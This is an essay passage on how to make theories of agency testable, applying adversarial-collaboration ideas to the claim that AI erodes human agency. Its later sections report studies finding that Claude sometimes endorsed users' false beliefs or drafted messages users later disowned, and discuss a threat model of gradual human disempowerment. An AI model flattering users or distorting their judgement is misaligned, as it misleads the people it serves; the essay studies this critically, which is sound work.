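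Neither Smith's picture of human agency nor Godwin's predicts anything by itself. Suppose a town needs to save water. A follower of Smith might raise the price, while a follower of Godwin might write to every household to explain the drought. If the letters work, the follower of Smith can say that people wanted to think well of themselves, which Smith counted as a motive. To make a claim that could be proved wrong, he has to be more specific, for instance by predicting that raising the price by a tenth will save more water than the letters.

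### Defences against evidence

Schumpeter was confident that bad visions die out, because a vision leads people to collect facts, and those facts eventually discredit whatever they contradict. But this happens only if people accept the facts as evidence against the vision. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman, examines how believers avoid doing so. It distinguishes defence mechanisms, which are part of a belief system's own structure, from immunising strategies, which are arguments that defenders bring in from outside.

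Freud's idea of resistance is a built-in protection against refutation. His theory implies that patients will resist true interpretations, because they have repressed the truth for a reason. An analyst can therefore take a patient's "no" as a sign that the interpretation is right. By contrast, some parapsychologists explain failed experiments by saying that a sceptic in the room suppresses psychic powers. They have added this explanation, since the claim that some people can read minds doesn't imply it.

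A theory's built-in defence may still be true. Patients may, for example, reject an analyst's correct interpretations out of resistance. The analyst could test whether a rejection is evidence for his interpretation by sometimes offering one he has made up. If patients reject the invented interpretations in the same way and just as often, their rejection is not evidence that he is right.

The remedy depends on what protects a theory from refutation. Parapsychologists could drop the excuse about sceptics and leave the claim about mind-reading as testable as it was before, whereas Freudians could not drop the concept of resistance without changing their theory. Popper saw a similar difference between Marx's theory and Freud's.

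Boudry and Braeckman also describe people who switch between two versions of a theory. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this after a medieval castle, where people want to live on the open land (the bailey) but retreat to a stone tower (the motte) when someone attacks. For example, a man might claim that "people always pursue their own interests", then retreat to "people always pursue some goal" when a critic mentions anonymous gifts to charity. If he returns to the first claim once the critic has left, he is asserting the more interesting claim after defending only the safer one.

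### Five questions

Five questions help show how close a vision is to being a testable framework. For each question, at least one of the four views of what a theory of agency must do supports asking it, and at least one gives a reason to reject it.

1. Which claims are constitutive and which are empirical? Once a theorist has sorted them, he can't retreat from a risky claim to a safe definition without others noticing. Those who think the core of a theory of agency is a definition have the most reason to ask this, since they need to show where the definition ends. Lakatos would object that no claim is irrefutable by nature, and would ask what researchers have achieved by protecting this one.

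2. Does a process theory follow from the framework, or is it merely compatible with it? A failed prediction can count against a framework only if someone derived the prediction from it, together with stated assumptions. That is why Popper's view supports the question. Those who judge frameworks by the research they produce would find it too strict, as O'Donnell did when he defended theories that only help a researcher think of a good experiment. A quick check is whether someone who rejected the framework could have made the same prediction just as easily.

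3. Did researchers fix their auxiliary assumptions before they saw the data? Popper wanted people to agree beforehand on what would refute a theory. Those who measure testability in degrees have another reason to ask, since prospect theory did so much worse on losses when its parameters came from earlier research. Lakatos, once he had accepted Zahar's definition of a new fact, would have said that the date doesn't matter. But dates are much easier to check than how a theorist arrived at a theory.

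4. Which rival expects something different? Measuring the power of a test requires a rival, and so does Lakatos's way of judging research programmes. A strict follower of Popper would reject the question and ask only what the theory forbids. But a theory can forbid things that nobody expected anyway. A theory of agency on which no beginner masters the piano in an hour rules something out, yet we learn nothing about it by watching beginners.

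5. What result would make its holders give up a named part? This is Popper's demand with an answer to Duhem added, since the holders say before the test which of their assumptions will take the blame. People who regard the core as a definition would refuse to name any result that would refute it. They can still name another part, as Bandura could have done with his claim that self-efficacy is the central mechanism of agency.

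No new framework will do well on all five, and it would be foolish to reject one for that. It is a bad sign when a vision's supporters, after many years, have derived no process theory from it and still can't say what evidence would count against it.

### Making rivals agree on a test

Researchers rarely volunteer what would prove them wrong, but adversarial collaboration, a method promoted by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, requires them to. Researchers with rival theories design an experiment together. Beforehand, they write down their assumptions, what each theory predicts, and how they will interpret each result, including which results would count against each theory.

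A large recent example concerns consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and areas at the front of the brain play an important part in this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system work as a unified whole, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of unity mainly at the back of the brain.

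Supporters of both theories agreed on the design and the predictions with a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, which ran the experiment. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that 256 people looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and objects, that stayed on the screen for different lengths of time. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors around the head, or electrodes already implanted in patients for medical reasons.

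| | Workspace theorists expected | Integrated information theorists expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain carries information about the image | The front as well as the back | The back is enough | The front carried the kind of image, such as face or object, but not which way it faced |
| Activity while the image stays on | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it stays | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no second burst at the front |
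| Which areas synchronise | Front and back, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as it stays | Front and back did, but lasting synchrony within the back did not appear |

Each theory therefore had at least one clear failure. Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that their prediction about synchrony had failed, but they counted their other two predictions as successes and said the results supported their overall claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene, the leading workspace theorist, saw confirmation in the burst of frontal activity after an image appeared, and treated the lack of a second burst when it disappeared as the main challenge. A defender could explain the missing burst by supposing that people had lost interest in the image and never consciously noticed it disappear. Nobody had specified that assumption beforehand,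 but researchers could test it by asking people to press a button when the image disappears.

Neither camp gave up its theory. Both counted their successes in favour of the theory as a whole and treated their failures as problems with one part of it. But the written predictions were still valuable, because they made it impossible for either camp to deny that it had failed.

An adversarial collaboration can't guarantee that the predictions it tests follow from the theories. The core of integrated information theory is a mathematical measure of unity that nobody can calculate for a whole brain, so its supporters reached their predictions by assuming that the wiring at the back of the brain suits the theory better than the wiring at the front. After the consortium announced its first results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, partly because they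 thought the predictions had little to do with its core. Their complaint about the predictions was reasonable, though the label was needlessly insulting.

The choice of rivals also limits what anyone can conclude from a test. According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain. A theory that beat one of these rivals would still have 20 others to be tested against.

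If Bandura and Vancouver had first agreed on a task that people can learn and a way to raise the learners' confidence, Bandura would have found it much harder to explain away a negative effect.

### Does AI erode human agency?

People who say that AI erodes human agency may be worried about a student who lets a chatbot choose her degree, or about a society that no longer controls its economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that society could lose control in this way even if no AI system tries to seize power.

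In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems need human work and thought. Workers have received about 60% of US national output for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on employing people will lose out to those that don't. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Losses in one area will also spread to others, since rich companies can buy political influence. In the end people would be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and might not survive.

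Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and call people disempowered if they can't influence outcomes. By these definitions, a society could satisfy most wants while its members decide nothing. They foresee something like this, and warn that prosperity may mask the loss of power. Rising living standards would therefore not count against their theory, which is acceptable as long as other evidence could.

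Kulveit and colleagues' most important empirical claim is that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Political scientists have tested a similar idea on governments that live off oil instead of taxes. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing oil income had generally not made them less democratic. The evidence is mixed, and Kulveit and colleagues could object that every past government, however rich, still needed people as soldiers and officials. That is true, but if they dismiss unfavourable history for that reason, they also can't cite history in support of their claim.

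### What researchers have measured

Two studies come closest to testing whether AI erodes agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment, and measures six behaviours through which an AI assistant might support it. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, 25 models answered all 3,000, and another language model scored the answers.

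| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long passage | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem, but not for the answer | 33.5% |
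| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The scores don't show a general decline. Some of the newest models asked clarifying questions far more often than older models, most of which hardly ever asked any. But on social boundaries, scores for Anthropic's models fell from about 90% for several versions of Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4.

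The averages also depend on how hard the researchers made the tests. At first, models consistently declined to make major decisions for users, so Sturgeon and colleagues added reasons why the assistant should decide, such as the user's stress. This made the models easier to tell apart, but it means 39.2% is not an estimate of how assistants usually behave.

Whether an assistant supports agency depends partly on the definition used. An assistant loses points on the benchmark if it chooses a job for someone who asks it to, but Bandura counted getting others to act for you as a form of agency, which he called proxy agency. Ordinary people also disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, a typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The language model that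 did the scoring agreed more closely with the average rater, at 0.58.

No real users took part in the main test, so it shows what assistants do, not what happens to anyone's agency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real people's conversations with Claude, 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025. It counts someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

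A conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude to rate it as none, mild, moderate or severe. About one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, usually because Claude endorsed what the user already believed. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

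They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In about one in 5,600, a user had acted against her own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". These figures may be too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

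Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe".

A more serious limitation is that the study has no comparison group. A rival view is that people who want their suspicions confirmed will turn to friends, online forums or fortune-tellers if they don't have AI, so Claude's users would have had about as many false beliefs and regrets without it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, signs of potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude or its users had changed. An experiment could test the rival view better by giving some people an ordinary assistant, others one that helps them reach their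 own judgement, and a third group none, then counting the decisions each group regrets after six months.

### What the studies leave untouched

The claim that AI erodes human agency has several parts, and the two studies bear only on the first few:

| Part of the claim | Evidence from the two studies |
|---|---|
| Assistants act in ways that could weaken a user's agency | Both, though Sturgeon and colleagues used imaginary users |
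| Some users end up with false beliefs or regrets | Sharma and colleagues found rare cases |
| AI causes more of this than there would otherwise be | Neither |
| Institutions serve people less as they need them less | Neither |
| Society loses control and can't regain it | Neither |

Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between their study and the long-run claim. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI distorts its users' judgement, more and more important work will express values that nobody holds. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who worked on the study, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The link is plausible, but the study is only compatible with the larger theory and does not follow from it. People could lose influence even if every chatbot respected their judgement perfectly, because companies could still replace their workers. They could also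 keep some influence if every chatbot flattered them, because they could still vote a government out.

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure the long-run loss. They would track AI's share of national output, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture they produce, and how complicated laws become. This is a real step towards a process theory. But they don't say how far any of these numbers must move, or by when, and they list the tipping points as a question for research. Until someone sets those thresholds and dates, a fall in workers' share of output will look like confirmation, but a steady share won't count against the prediction because the fall could still come later.

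Their forecast also describes what will happen if people don't act to prevent it. That condition is sensible for a warning, since people who heed a warning may make it false. But the forecasters could use it to excuse a failed forecast if they were free to decide afterwards which actions had prevented the outcome. They can avoid this by naming in advance the laws or agreements they think would be enough to prevent it.

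Jedlička (2026) makes rival predictions in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of the ways people resist. On his reading, their feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects movements against AI, conflict between groups, and countries that go different ways. He also thinks that people's expectations of the technology may cause the biggest disruption before it arrives. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and think that those who resist will lose to competitors who don't. Jedlička's alternative is also hard to refute, because nearly any outcome would fit a future that can branch, reverse or change abruptly.

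The two accounts still differ over what happens to rules that keep people in charge. Suppose several countries require a human to make the final decision on loans, court sentences and hiring. Kulveit and colleagues should expect most of these rules to become empty formalities as AI improves, and the countries that enforce them to fall behind. Jedlička should expect at least some to last, and public anger to produce more of them. Researchers could choose now which rules to track, agree on what counts as an empty formality, and check every few years how often humans overrule the AI when they have good reason to.

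Kulveit and colleagues have not said what result would make them give up part of their theory, but they could. If companies run almost entirely on AI changed their conduct in response to customers and voters as readily as similar companies staffed by humans, that would count heavily against the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. The claim that the loss would be permanent is harder to test, because nobody can observe that it will never be undone. Researchers could at least record how often organisations that hand a decision to AI later take it back, and whether this becomes rarer as their staff forget how to make the decision themselves.
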